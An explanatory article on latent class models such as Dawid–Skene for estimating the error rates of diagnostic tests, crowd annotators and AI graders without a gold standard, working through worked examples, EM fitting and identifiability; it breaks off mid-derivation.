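# Latent class models for estimating grader accuracy without a gold standard

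## The problem: judging graders when no verdict is certain

Latent class models are statistical models for items whose true category nobody can observe directly. They infer both the category and the reliability of each measurement source from the pattern of several imperfect measurements. Epidemiologists use them to estimate how often diagnostic tests are wrong. Researchers in crowdsourcing and machine learning use them to estimate the reliability of human annotators and of AI systems that grade other AI systems' output.

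A grader is any person, medical test or AI model that gives a verdict on an item. In the simplest case, the grader either flags the item as a failure or passes it. For a tuberculosis test, a failure is a person with tuberculosis. For an AI grader, a language model that many papers call an LLM judge, a failure may be a false statement or an unsafe reply.

Investigators normally measure a grader's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with a gold standard, a reference verdict that they can treat as true. For example, cardiologists check a stress electrocardiogram, which can miss coronary artery disease, against arteriography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. Often no gold standard is available. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, listed cost, risk to the patient and ethical objections among the reasons, and cited a finding that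 about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined gold standard.

Subtle disease is harder still, because the experts who would supply the reference disagree. In *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, Yerushalmy (1947) analysed five specialists' independent readings of chest X-rays from some 1,200 people at a Veterans' Administration institution. On the large celluloid film, the usual standard, one reader called 50 of 1,256 films positive for tuberculosis and another called 100. Another reader, on his first pass, missed 22 percent of the films he called positive on his second. Yerushalmy described the position as "a vicious circle" because one must know who is ill to compare the tests, and can find out only from the tests.

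Open-ended AI output raises the same difficulty. There is no answer key for whether a reply is manipulative, as there is for an arithmetic problem. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that expert ratings remain the standard for AI graders where the question involves normative judgment, as in safety assessment, but experts are fallible graders too. Many evaluations do not apply even this standard. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either take the AI grader's verdicts as ground truth or try to correct them with heuristics, such as asking the question in several wordings.

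### The basic quantities

Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that a grader flags an item that is a failure. A test that detects 80 of 100 infected people has a sensitivity of 0.80. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that a grader passes an item that is not a failure, so a test that clears 95 of 100 healthy people has a specificity of 0.95. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a grader that flags every item has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

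Prevalence (θ) is the true share of items that are failures. If 100 of 1,000 chatbot replies contain an invented fact, the prevalence of invented facts is 0.10, no matter how many replies the graders flag.

*Index for rating diagnostic tests* (Youden, 1950) proposes a single number for comparing imperfect tests, J = Se + Sp − 1. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that flags 30 percent of failures and 30 percent of everything else has J = 0, and its verdicts carry no information. A grader with a positive J can still perform very poorly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) evaluated a small language model that accepted 78.6 percent of the items it should have rejected. The model's two error rates summed to 0.908, so its J was 0.092.

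A latent class is an item's true status when no one has observed it. For example, a reply either contains an invented fact or does not, but the data include only the graders' opinions, so a model has to infer the status from them.

Conditional independence means that, among items of the same true status, knowing one grader's verdict doesn't help predict another's. For example, an X-ray and a blood test err independently if the blood test is just as likely to detect an infected patient the X-ray missed as any other infected patient. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, considered the assumption reasonable for tests with unrelated bases and also used an X-ray and a blood test as their example. Under this assumption, the raw verdicts of two good tests are still related, and will often agree, because both tests respond to the disease.

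The running example uses three invented graders. Grader A is a human reviewer, and B and C are AI graders. All three examine the same items, 10 percent of which are failures, and they err independently.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Share of items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (human) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| B (AI) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 18.0% |
| C (AI) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 11.5% |

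### From the flag rate to the prevalence

The last column of the table follows from the others. A grader's flags come from two places: it flags a share Se of the failures, which make up θ of all items, and it wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the remaining 1 − θ. Writing p for the flag rate,

p = θSe + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp).

For A this gives 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125. A flags 12.5 percent of items although 10 percent fail, because its false alarms (4.5 percent of all items) outnumber its missed failures (2 percent). The flag rate equals the prevalence only if the two kinds of mistake cancel.

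Collecting the terms in θ turns the equation into p = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. For A, the formula gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.10, or 10 percent. It gives the same result for B and C, whose flag rates are 18 and 11.5 percent.

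The denominator is Youden's J, and it causes most of the formula's weaknesses. At J = 0 the formula is undefined, because the flag rate is the same at every prevalence. A small J magnifies sampling error. Over 1,000 items, A's flag rate has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point, and dividing by 0.75 raises that to 1.4 points for the prevalence. Errors in the assumed sensitivity and specificity also distort the estimate, and when failures are rare, an error in specificity matters much more. Taking A's specificity to be 0.93 instead of 0.95 would change the estimated prevalence from 10 percent to 7.5 percent, while taking its sensitivity to be 0.78 instead of 0.80 would change it only to 10.3 percent. The formula can even return a negative prevalence. This would happen if A flagged 3 percent of a batch, because its specificity implies a 5 percent flag rate even when there are no failures.

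Edwards, Zivich and colleagues work through a real case in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In an East African health survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 percent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941, from 221 infected people, and its specificity at 0.969, from 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity with only 32 people.

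AI evaluation now uses the same formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both estimate an AI grader's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set, a batch of items with known labels, and then correct its verdicts on the rest. The earlier paper takes those labels from humans, defines truth as human judgment, and leaves modeling disagreement among the humans for future work. That definition is workable for estimating what people would say, but if the question is whether the items really are failures, the humans' own errors enter the calculation.

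### When the reference is itself wrong

We can calculate how much they matter for the invented graders. Suppose an evaluator takes A, the human, as the gold standard and measures B against it on 10,000 items, 1,000 of which are failures. A flags 800 of the failures and 450 of the 9,000 sound items, so the evaluator believes there are 1,250 failures. B flags 720 (90 percent) of the 800 real failures and 45 (10 percent) of the 450 false ones. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 765 / 1,250, or 0.61, while its true sensitivity is 0.90.

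B's apparent sensitivity falls almost entirely because the 405 sound items that A flagged and B correctly passed now count as misses by B. B's apparent specificity falls less, from 0.90 to 0.88, because the 200 failures that A missed are few compared with the thousands of sound items that A passed. Hui and Walter stated the general rule that ignoring the standard's false positives inflates the new test's false negative rate, and ignoring the standard's false negatives inflates the new test's false positive rate. Their example was computer diagnosis, whose error rates look higher than they are when the physician's diagnosis is treated as correct.

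B is in fact the better grader of the two by Youden's index, 0.80 against 0.75. Measured against A, it scores 0.49. Yerushalmy had warned of this consequence too, that a fixed standard delays the recognition of a technique better than itself. The distortion depends heavily on prevalence. If half the items were failures, A's false alarms would be a small part of its flags and B's apparent sensitivity would be 0.85. Evaluations that search for rare failures are the ones in which an imperfect reference misleads most. (All of this supposes independent errors. A grader that shares the reference's mistakes gets credit for them.)

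### Why agreement is not accuracy

An evaluator without a gold standard may fall back on asking how often the graders agree. The most common measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which two graders would give the same verdict if each flagged items at random at its own flag rate. A and B agree on 84.8 percent of items. By chance they would agree on 0.125 × 0.18 + 0.875 × 0.82 = 74 percent, so kappa is (0.848 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.42.

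A and C agree more often, on 87.7 percent of items, and their kappa is also 0.42. So raw agreement with the human favours C, and kappa does not separate the two AI graders, even though C misses 30 percent of failures and B misses 10 percent. No threshold for "acceptable" kappa would reveal this difference.

Kappa can also change while the graders' error rates stay the same. Walter and Irwig pointed out that it tends to fall when the condition is very rare or very common. With the same A and B, kappa would be 0.60 if half the items were failures and 0.08 if one in a hundred were. A low kappa on a set with few failures may therefore reflect only their rarity.

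Passonneau and Carpenter argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate labels. Their objection is that an analysis of agreement counts a shared mistake the same as a shared correct answer. Two identical copies of C would have a kappa of 1 but miss the same 30 percent of failures. Two graders who were always wrong would also have a kappa of 1.

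This limits what a typical validation of an AI grader can establish. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, had six people label 90 model responses, with two people labelling each response, and had an AI grader label the same 90. The AI grader agreed with the people in 86.7 percent of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71, about as well as the people agreed with one another. This is fair evidence that the AI grader can stand in for one more human annotator on this task, but it doesn't show how often the grader or the people are right.

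### What independent errors make possible

Agreement does carry information about accuracy if there are enough graders and one can say something about how they err. If A and B flagged items at random, they would both flag 0.125 × 0.18 = 2.25 percent of items. They both flag 7.65 percent. Under conditional independence, the whole excess of 5.40 points must come from the true status of the items, and more accurate graders produce a larger excess. For A and C the excess is 4.39 points. Since A takes part in both comparisons, the ratio of the two figures, 1.23, is the ratio of B's Youden index to C's, 0.80 to 0.65, and it can be calculated without knowing the true status of any item. The central idea of the method is that if graders err independently, one can work back from the pattern of their agreement to their error rates, and from those to the prevalence. If they tend to err on the same items,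 shared mistakes add to the excess and the method overestimates their accuracy.

### From X-ray readers to AI graders

Yerushalmy dealt with the circularity by pooling all the readings. Each person in his study had 20 readings, from five readers on four kinds of film, and he counted a person as positive if at least 11 of them were positive. For the 62 people who met that threshold, readers gave 250 positive readings out of a possible 310 on celluloid film, the accepted standard, and 259 on each of the other three kinds. He concluded that celluloid was no better than the others. His method gave every reader and every technique equal weight, which he acknowledged was an assumption. In a discussion printed with the paper, the statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed a mathematical model that began by dividing the population into three categories of disease.

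Latent structure analysis, which social scientists developed around 1950, explains the associations among a person's answers to several questions by an unobserved class to which the person belongs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presented a similar model for clinical data. It gave each grader separate error rates and estimated them with the EM algorithm, an iterative procedure, without knowing the patients' true status. The data included five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. A year later Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough to estimate error rates this way if investigators apply both in two populations with different prevalences. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) still calls Hui and Walter's model the "traditional" latent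 class model for test accuracy.

Walter and Irwig's 1988 review brought this scattered literature together under the heading of latent class models. In its main example, three readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. Taking the majority verdict as the truth gives a prevalence of 4.5 percent and miss rates of 15, 25 and 16 percent for the three readers. The latent class model gives a prevalence of 5.4 percent and miss rates of 24, 36 and 25 percent. The majority verdict would be expected to understate the miss rates, because each reader's own vote helps decide it. But the standard errors on the model's miss rates are 11 to 17 percentage points, large enough to cover the gap between the two sets of estimates. They are this large despite the sample size because so few of the men had the condition.

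Crowdsourcing provided a new source of data for the models, with many cheap verdicts on each item from annotators of unknown quality. Passonneau and Carpenter fitted the Dawid–Skene model to word-sense labels from up to 25 annotators per item, collected at less than half the cost of the conventional approach. The mathematics is the same for any kind of grader, and the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, presents the same model for human raters and diagnostic procedures.

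The problem has most recently arisen with AI graders. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses the Dawid–Skene model to merge the labels of two AI classifiers, starting from 400 human labels. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the model to panels of AI graders, assuming they err independently given the true label. It also observes that a measure of doubt based on split votes is zero for any unanimous panel, even one that is wrong. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces the approach back to Dawid and Skene but does not assume that graders err independently. The paper argues that without this assumption, their method cannot recover the error rates, and verdicts alone no longer determine how accurate the graders are.

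## The Dawid–Skene model and how it is fitted

The Dawid–Skene model is the standard way to estimate graders' error rates from their pattern of agreement. It combines the share of items in each class, a table of error rates for each grader, and the assumption that graders err independently. Dawid and Skene designed it for records with more than two possible answers, so the classes can be four grades of fitness for surgery as well as a simple split between failure and no failure.

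### The parts of the model

Suppose that items fall into K classes, with a share πₖ in class k. With two classes, the share of failures is the prevalence θ. Each grader j has a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible verdict. The entry e(j, k, l) is the probability that grader j gives verdict l to an item of class k. For example, grader A's matrix has the row (0.80, 0.20) for failures and the row (0.05, 0.95) for sound items. A's sensitivity is therefore 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95, and the other two entries are the matching error rates.

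Nobody observes an item's class, so the probability of the verdicts on it is a sum over the classes it might belong to. Multiplying these sums over all items gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole data set under a given set of shares and error rates:

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ₙ e(jₙ, k, yₙ)

The last product runs over the verdicts on item i, where jₙ is the grader who gave verdict n and yₙ is the verdict itself. Multiplying the verdicts' probabilities within each class relies on conditional independence.

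This form does not require every grader to examine every item exactly once. Passonneau and Carpenter store the data as a list with one row per verdict, so a missing verdict has no row and a repeated one has two. According to Stan's documentation, the extension to such incomplete data is relatively straightforward. It assumes that graders do not skip items for reasons connected with the true class, as they would if they avoided borderline failures. It also assumes that a grader's two verdicts on the same item are as independent as verdicts from two different graders, which is doubtful if the grader misreads the same feature both times.

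The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of classes. A model with K classes has K − 1 free class shares, plus K(K − 1) free error rates for each grader. That makes 7 unknowns for three graders and two classes, and 63 for five graders and four classes.

### From verdicts to the class of an item

If an evaluator knew the class shares and error rates, Bayes' rule would give the posterior for each item, which is the probability of each class given the verdicts. In the example with three invented graders, 10 percent of items are failures. If A and B flag an item and C passes it, the probability of that pattern is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.216 for a failure and 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.00475 for a sound item. Multiplying by the class shares gives 0.0216 and 0.0043, so the posterior probability of failure is 0.0216 / 0.0259 = 0.83. If only B flags the item, the two products are 0.0054 and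 0.0812, and the posterior probability of failure is 0.06.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, showed that this calculation is a weighted vote. They worked with the log-odds of failure, the natural logarithm of the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. On that scale each flag adds a fixed amount to a baseline, which is the log-odds for an item that nobody flags. The amount a grader's flag adds is

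weight = ln[Se / (1 − Se)] + ln[Sp / (1 − Sp)].

The baseline for the invented graders is −7.11, and the weights are 4.33 for A, 4.39 for B and 3.79 for C. An item is more likely than not to be a failure when its total is above zero. It takes at least two flags to bring the total above zero, and any two will do, so the model's classifications are the same as those of a majority vote.

With these graders, that coincidence holds only when the prevalence of failures is between about 4 and 63 percent. If it were 1 percent, the baseline would fall to −9.50, and an item flagged by A and B would have a posterior probability of failure of only 0.31. The evaluator would need all three flags to call an item a probable failure.

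The weighted vote also departs from the majority when graders differ greatly in quality. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators with Youden indices of 0.35 choose category 1, and a third with an index of 0.70 chooses category 2. Category 1 has a prevalence of 0.2, and its posterior is only 0.11 despite its two votes. Its low prevalence is only part of the reason, since the posterior would still be only 0.34 if the categories were equally common.

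A single weight per grader hides the difference between how informative its flags and its passes are. C is the weakest of the invented graders by Youden's index and B is the strongest, but a flag from C is better evidence of failure than a flag from B. C flags failures 14 times as often as it flags sound items (0.70 against 0.05), while for B the ratio is 9. A pass from B is better evidence that an item is sound than a pass from C, because B rarely passes a failure.

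A grader with J = 0 has a weight of zero, so its verdicts have no effect. A grader with a negative J has a negative weight, so its flags count as evidence that an item is sound. Passonneau and Carpenter note that an annotator who is always wrong is as informative as a perfect one, provided that the model can distinguish the two. It can't if too many annotators are always wrong, because swapping the class labels leaves the likelihood unchanged.

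### The EM algorithm

In practice the evaluator knows neither the classes nor the error rates. The EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm alternates between them, estimating each from the current version of the other:

1. Give each item a provisional class by majority vote.
2. Estimate the shares and each grader's error rates from the provisional classes (the M-step).
3. Use those estimates to calculate every item's posterior (the E-step).
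4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the posteriors in place of the provisional classes, until the estimates settle.

From the second round onward, the M-step uses fractional counts. An item with a posterior of 0.83 counts as 0.83 of a failure and 0.17 of a sound item. If A flagged it, A is credited with 0.83 of a detection and charged with 0.17 of a false alarm. For two classes, writing qᵢ for item i's posterior probability of failure, the updates for a grader are

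Se = (sum of qᵢ over the items it flagged) / (sum of qᵢ over all the items it graded),

Sp = (sum of 1 − qᵢ over the items it passed) / (sum of 1 − qᵢ over all the items it graded),

and the new prevalence is the average of qᵢ over all items.

The table below shows the algorithm's progress on the invented graders. The algorithm is given the exact long-run frequency of each pattern of verdicts, so its estimates converge on the true values. With a real sample, the estimates would differ from the true values because of sampling error.

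| Quantity | From majority vote | After one round | After two rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Sensitivity of A | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.808 | 0.800 |
| Sensitivity of B | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| Sensitivity of C | 0.744 | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.700 |
| Specificity of A | 0.955 | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.950 |
| Specificity of B | 0.904 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
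| Specificity of C | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Majority vote makes all three graders look more accurate than they are. The first round removes most of this excess, and the second removes much less. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". It is slowest when the verdicts leave many items in doubt, and a small change between rounds does not mean the estimates are close to their limit. Here, the prevalence estimate hardly changes between the first and second rounds, although it has not yet reached 0.100.

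### The anaesthetists

The original example has five anaesthetists and 45 patients. Each anaesthetist placed every patient in one of four categories of fitness, and the first did so three times, which makes 315 ratings. All seven ratings agree for only 16 of the patients. The fitted model puts 18 patients in category 1, 19 in category 2, five in category 3 and three in category 4. Counting the ratings that match those categories gives a close approximation to the anaesthetists' estimated accuracy:

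| Anaesthetist | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 of 54 | 50 of 57 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 9 |
| Second | 15 of 18 | 12 of 19 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Third | 18 of 18 | 15 of 19 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Fourth | 17 of 18 | 16 of 19 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Fifth | 18 of 18 | 14 of 19 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

The matrices also show the direction of the errors. The second anaesthetist placed six of the 19 category 2 patients in category 3 and only one in category 1. The fifth rated three too low and two too high.

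The right-hand columns are based on very few patients, and they show the problem caused by an empty cell in a confusion matrix. One patient received a 3 in five of the seven ratings, but the model puts this patient in category 4. The second anaesthetist had given the patient a 4, and the model estimates a zero probability of this anaesthetist giving a 4 to a patient in category 3. That zero rules out category 3 for this patient, whatever the other ratings were. The second anaesthetist rated exactly three patients 4, and they are the three patients in the model's category 4. The perfect scores in the table may therefore reflect skill, or they may only mean that the model's category 4 follows this anaesthetist's use of the rating, and the data contain no outside check to show which.

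Once the algorithm has set a cell to zero, the cell stays at zero, because the next E-step gives no weight to the items that would fill it. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count before dividing. Passonneau and Carpenter added a fraction of a count, which is equivalent to a weak prior. Adding a whole count to every cell and category in the anaesthetists' data would lower the disputed patient's posterior for category 4 from 1 to 0.87. Another option for graders with few verdicts is to pool information across graders.

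*Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams, Skene and colleagues, 1980) applied maximum likelihood to a larger set of judgments, made by ten anaesthetists on data from 200 patients. It compared each anaesthetist's judgments with the estimated "true" categories and placed the differences on a scale from optimism to pessimism. Those categories are still the consensus of the same ten people, corrected for their individual habits, so the scale would not show it if all ten were too optimistic about some kind of patient.

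### Starting values

The likelihood can have several peaks, and a round of EM never lowers it, so different starting values can lead to different answers, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM*. If every item starts with the same posterior, every class gets the same error rates and further rounds don't improve the estimates. A common precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Majority vote is a sensible first choice because it starts from the assumption that graders are mostly right.

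Zhang and colleagues replaced this guess with a calculation. They divide the graders into three groups and average the verdicts within each. Under conditional independence, the frequencies with which the verdicts of two or all three groups coincide are simple products of the class shares and the groups' error rates. A spectral method, which decomposes the tables of these frequencies in a way related to finding the eigenvalues of a matrix, recovers each group's average confusion matrix. Comparing one grader's verdicts with those of another group then gives that grader's own matrix. To match the recovered classes to the true ones, the method assumes that each group on average gives the right verdict more often than any particular wrong one, though individual graders may do worse.

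The paper proves that, with enough items, these starting values come arbitrarily close to the true error rates. If the start is close enough and there are enough graders, one round of EM labels every item correctly with high probability. The squared error of a grader's estimated rates for a class is then at most of the order of 1/m, apart from a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of items of that class that the grader labelled. No method can do better than 1/m in general. This limit is severe when failures are rare. In a set of 1,000 items with a prevalence of 10 percent, A sees about 100 failures, so its estimated sensitivity would have a standard error of 4 percentage points even if every item's true status were known.

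These guarantees apply to large crowds whose errors are independent. The number of items the proof requires rises with the inverse thirteenth power of a measure of how well the groups distinguish the classes, so halving that measure multiplies the requirement by more than 8,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such constants might be improvable. Three graders are too few to label every item correctly in any case. An evaluator who knew the exact error rates of A, B and C would still misclassify 2.1 percent of items, compared with 6.5 percent for one who relied on A alone.

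Their version of the E-step also treats all classes as equally common. This hardly matters when each item has many verdicts, but it would matter for a small panel looking for rare failures. The item that A and B flag and C passes would have a posterior of 0.98 instead of 0.83.

In their experiments the sophisticated start made little difference. They simulated 100 graders of very uneven quality, each labelling about a fifth of 1,000 items. Majority vote mislabelled 18.85 percent of the items, EM from a majority-vote start 7.65 percent, and EM from the spectral start 7.64 percent. The spectral start did converge in fewer rounds. Results on five real data sets were similar:

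| Task | Items | Graders | Error: majority vote | Error: EM from majority vote | Error: EM from spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 39 | 24.07% | 11.11% | 10.09% |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.12% | 7.12% |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 762 | 34.86% | 30.02% | 29.80% |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 52 | 19.58% | 16.66% | 16.89% |
| Relevance of search results | 2,665 | 177 | 26.93% | 15.74% | 15.86% |

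The textual entailment task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Fitting the model reduced the error on every task, by more than half for bird species but by only about five points for document quality, where each item had fewer than five verdicts on average. Better starting values for the fit can't make up for too little information in the verdicts.

### One accuracy per grader

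A simpler version of the model gives each grader a single probability of a correct verdict, whatever the item's class. Researchers call it the one-coin model because it treats whether the grader is right as the flip of one biased coin. The two-class Dawid–Skene model gives each grader two such probabilities, one for failures and one for sound items.

With one coin and two classes, the accuracies follow directly from how often pairs of graders agree. Let N(A, B) be half of the amount by which A and B's rate of agreement exceeds 0.5. If the model holds, N(A, B) is the product of the two graders' margins over guessing, so A's accuracy is

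0.5 + √[N(A, B) × N(A, C) / N(B, C)].

Zhang and colleagues use this formula to start EM for the one-coin model and show it needs far fewer items than the full version. The one-coin model's precision also does not depend on how common each class is.

That last advantage is deceptive when failures are rare, because a single accuracy then mostly measures specificity. In the invented example, 90 percent of items are sound and the graders' pairwise rates of agreement are 84.8, 87.7 and 84.0 percent. The formula gives accuracies of 0.94 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.93 for C, which are close to the true shares of correct verdicts. But these accuracies rank B last, though B misses the fewest failures, and they imply that A is wrong about 6 percent of failures when it misses 20 percent.

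### Training a classifier at the same time

The models so far use only the graders' verdicts. Raykar and colleagues added measured features of the items, such as the shape of a suspicious region on a scan. They replaced the common prevalence with a separate prior for each item, which comes from a logistic regression classifier that predicts failure from the item's features. The E-step combines this prediction with the graders' verdicts, and the M-step uses the new posteriors to refit the classifier and re-estimate the error rates. The trained classifier can then assess items that no grader has seen.

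They tested the method on 2,115 mammogram regions whose true status was known from biopsies, 497 of them malignant. Two simulated expert radiologists and three simulated novices, who did little better than chance, labelled the regions. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malignant region gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A classifier trained on the biopsy results reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.913 for the joint method and 0.882 for a classifier trained on majority votes. The joint method's advantage over majority vote in recovering the true labels grew when there were seven novices and only one expert, with an AUC of 0.967 against 0.872.

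The simulated radiologists err independently by construction, so this test shows how well the method works when its assumptions are true. A second test used four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, again with biopsies. The joint method's classifier scored 0.879, compared with 0.828 for majority vote's and 0.909 for one trained on the biopsies. But at recovering the labels, the method barely beat majority vote, 0.944 to 0.937. Raykar and colleagues concede that independence is not true in general. For example, nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their verdicts on malignant lesions are related. The method also assumes that the features carry no information about the graders' mistakes beyond the true class, which would fail if the same shadow caused both the classifier and the radiologists to err.

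### Word senses

Passonneau and Carpenter used the model on data with many labels per sentence and no reference. Trained students had already labelled the dictionary sense of each word in about 1,000 sentences, but most sentences had only one student's label. For 45 of those words, the researchers collected 20 to 25 new labels per sentence from 228 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All the workers' labels for a sentence cost $0.33 in total, compared with $0.70 per sentence for the students' labels.

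The students often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement was below 0.50 on 20 of the 45 words, and it was 0.20 on the verb "ask". The model still assigned a sense with a posterior probability of at least 0.99 to 83 percent of the sentences containing "ask". For 42 of the 45 words, about 80 percent or more of the inferred labels had posteriors above 0.99. The confusion matrices explain part of this certainty. On the verb "help", workers overused the first sense, and when one particular worker chose it, the true sense was often the sixth. The model therefore counts that worker's choice of the first sense as evidence for the sixth, whereas a majority vote would count it as an error or as support for the wrong sense.

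Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that a label inferred from many workers is preferable to one from a single trained annotator. But they had no independent truth to check the posteriors against, and in some cases the classes themselves were questionable. For the verb "meet", the students chose one sense in 19 percent of cases where the largest group of workers chose another, and the next edition of the dictionary dropped the workers' sense.

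Posteriors can also be high when each grader is only slightly better than chance. Suppose 25 graders are each right only 60 percent of the time and split 19 to 6 between two equally common classes. If they err independently, the posterior for the larger side is 0.995. But if a confusing sentence misleads most of them in the same way, the 19 votes provide much less evidence than 19 independent votes would. *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, a program posted on Stan's user forum, comes with a warning that correlated mistakes and differences in difficulty push the model's posteriors closer to 0 or 1 than they should be. To address this, *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds item-level effects such as difficulty to the model.

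## When the verdicts determine the answer

The EM algorithm returns estimates for any table of verdicts, even if the verdicts cannot determine a unique answer. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the model. If the error rates are not identifiable, different sets of them predict the same verdicts, and grading more items will not show which set is right. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010) note in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies* that even an infinite sample is sometimes not enough for a study that estimates prevalence with one imperfect test.

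### Counting frequencies and unknowns

Three graders who each flag or pass an item can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of verdicts. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 1, so seven of them fix the eighth, and the data supply seven free frequencies, or degrees of freedom. The model also has seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. In general, R graders of one population supply 2^R − 1 free frequencies for 2R + 1 unknowns. Walter and Irwig listed both counts for up to five graders:

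| Graders | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Two graders' verdicts on a single population don't determine the graders' accuracy, as the invented graders A and B show. A flags 12.5 percent of items, B flags 18 percent, and both flag the same 7.65 percent. The true values, with a prevalence of 10 percent, reproduce these three numbers. So does a prevalence of 20 percent, if A has a sensitivity of 0.605 and a specificity of 0.995, and B has a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.9325. Even if both graders are better than chance and err independently, their verdicts are compatible with every prevalence from 7 to 29 percent. The evaluator needs more information, such as known values for two of the unknowns or, as Hui and Walter proposed, verdicts from a second population with a different prevalence.

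Having enough frequencies is necessary but does not guarantee an answer. *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* (Jones, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) describes the belief that it does as common, and points out that the statistician Leo Goodman had refuted it in 1974. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes his counterexample, which has four binary verdicts and three classes, such as sound, borderline and failing items. This model has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, but the frequencies it can produce vary in only 13 independent directions. Certain combined changes to the unknowns therefore leave every prediction the same, so infinitely many answers fit equally well.

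The count can also be misleading with two classes. If C flags items at random, three graders still supply seven frequencies for seven unknowns. But C's verdicts carry no information about the items, so the accuracy of A and B is no better determined than it was without C.

### Solving for three graders

When three graders are all informative and err independently, one can calculate their error rates from the frequencies of their verdict combinations, without iteration. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived the formulas because they thought users could not see how the usual fitting procedure turned data into estimates. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, gave an equivalent solution for any number of classifiers. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of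 LLM Agents*, apply the formulas to three AI graders that judge whether an AI agent completed its task.

Let D be 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound item, and let Yⱼ be 1 if grader j flags the item and 0 if it passes it. The grader's average verdict is 1 − Spⱼ on sound items and Seⱼ on failures, a difference of Jⱼ. The deviation of a verdict from the grader's flag rate pⱼ is therefore

Yⱼ − pⱼ = Jⱼ(D − θ) + noise.

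The noise averages zero within each class. Under conditional independence, it is also unrelated to the other graders' noise. Multiplying two graders' deviations and averaging over all items gives their covariance. The noise drops out of this average, leaving Jⱼ × Jₖ times the variance of D, which is θ(1 − θ). Writing v for that variance,

cⱼₖ = vJⱼJₖ.

This covariance is the excess of joint flags over chance, which was 5.40 percentage points for A and B. Covariances alone cannot separate the prevalence from the graders' accuracy, because halving v and multiplying every J by √2 would leave them all unchanged. The average product of all three deviations, called the third central moment, provides the missing equation:

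T = v(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃.

Dividing the square of T by the product of the three covariances removes the J's:

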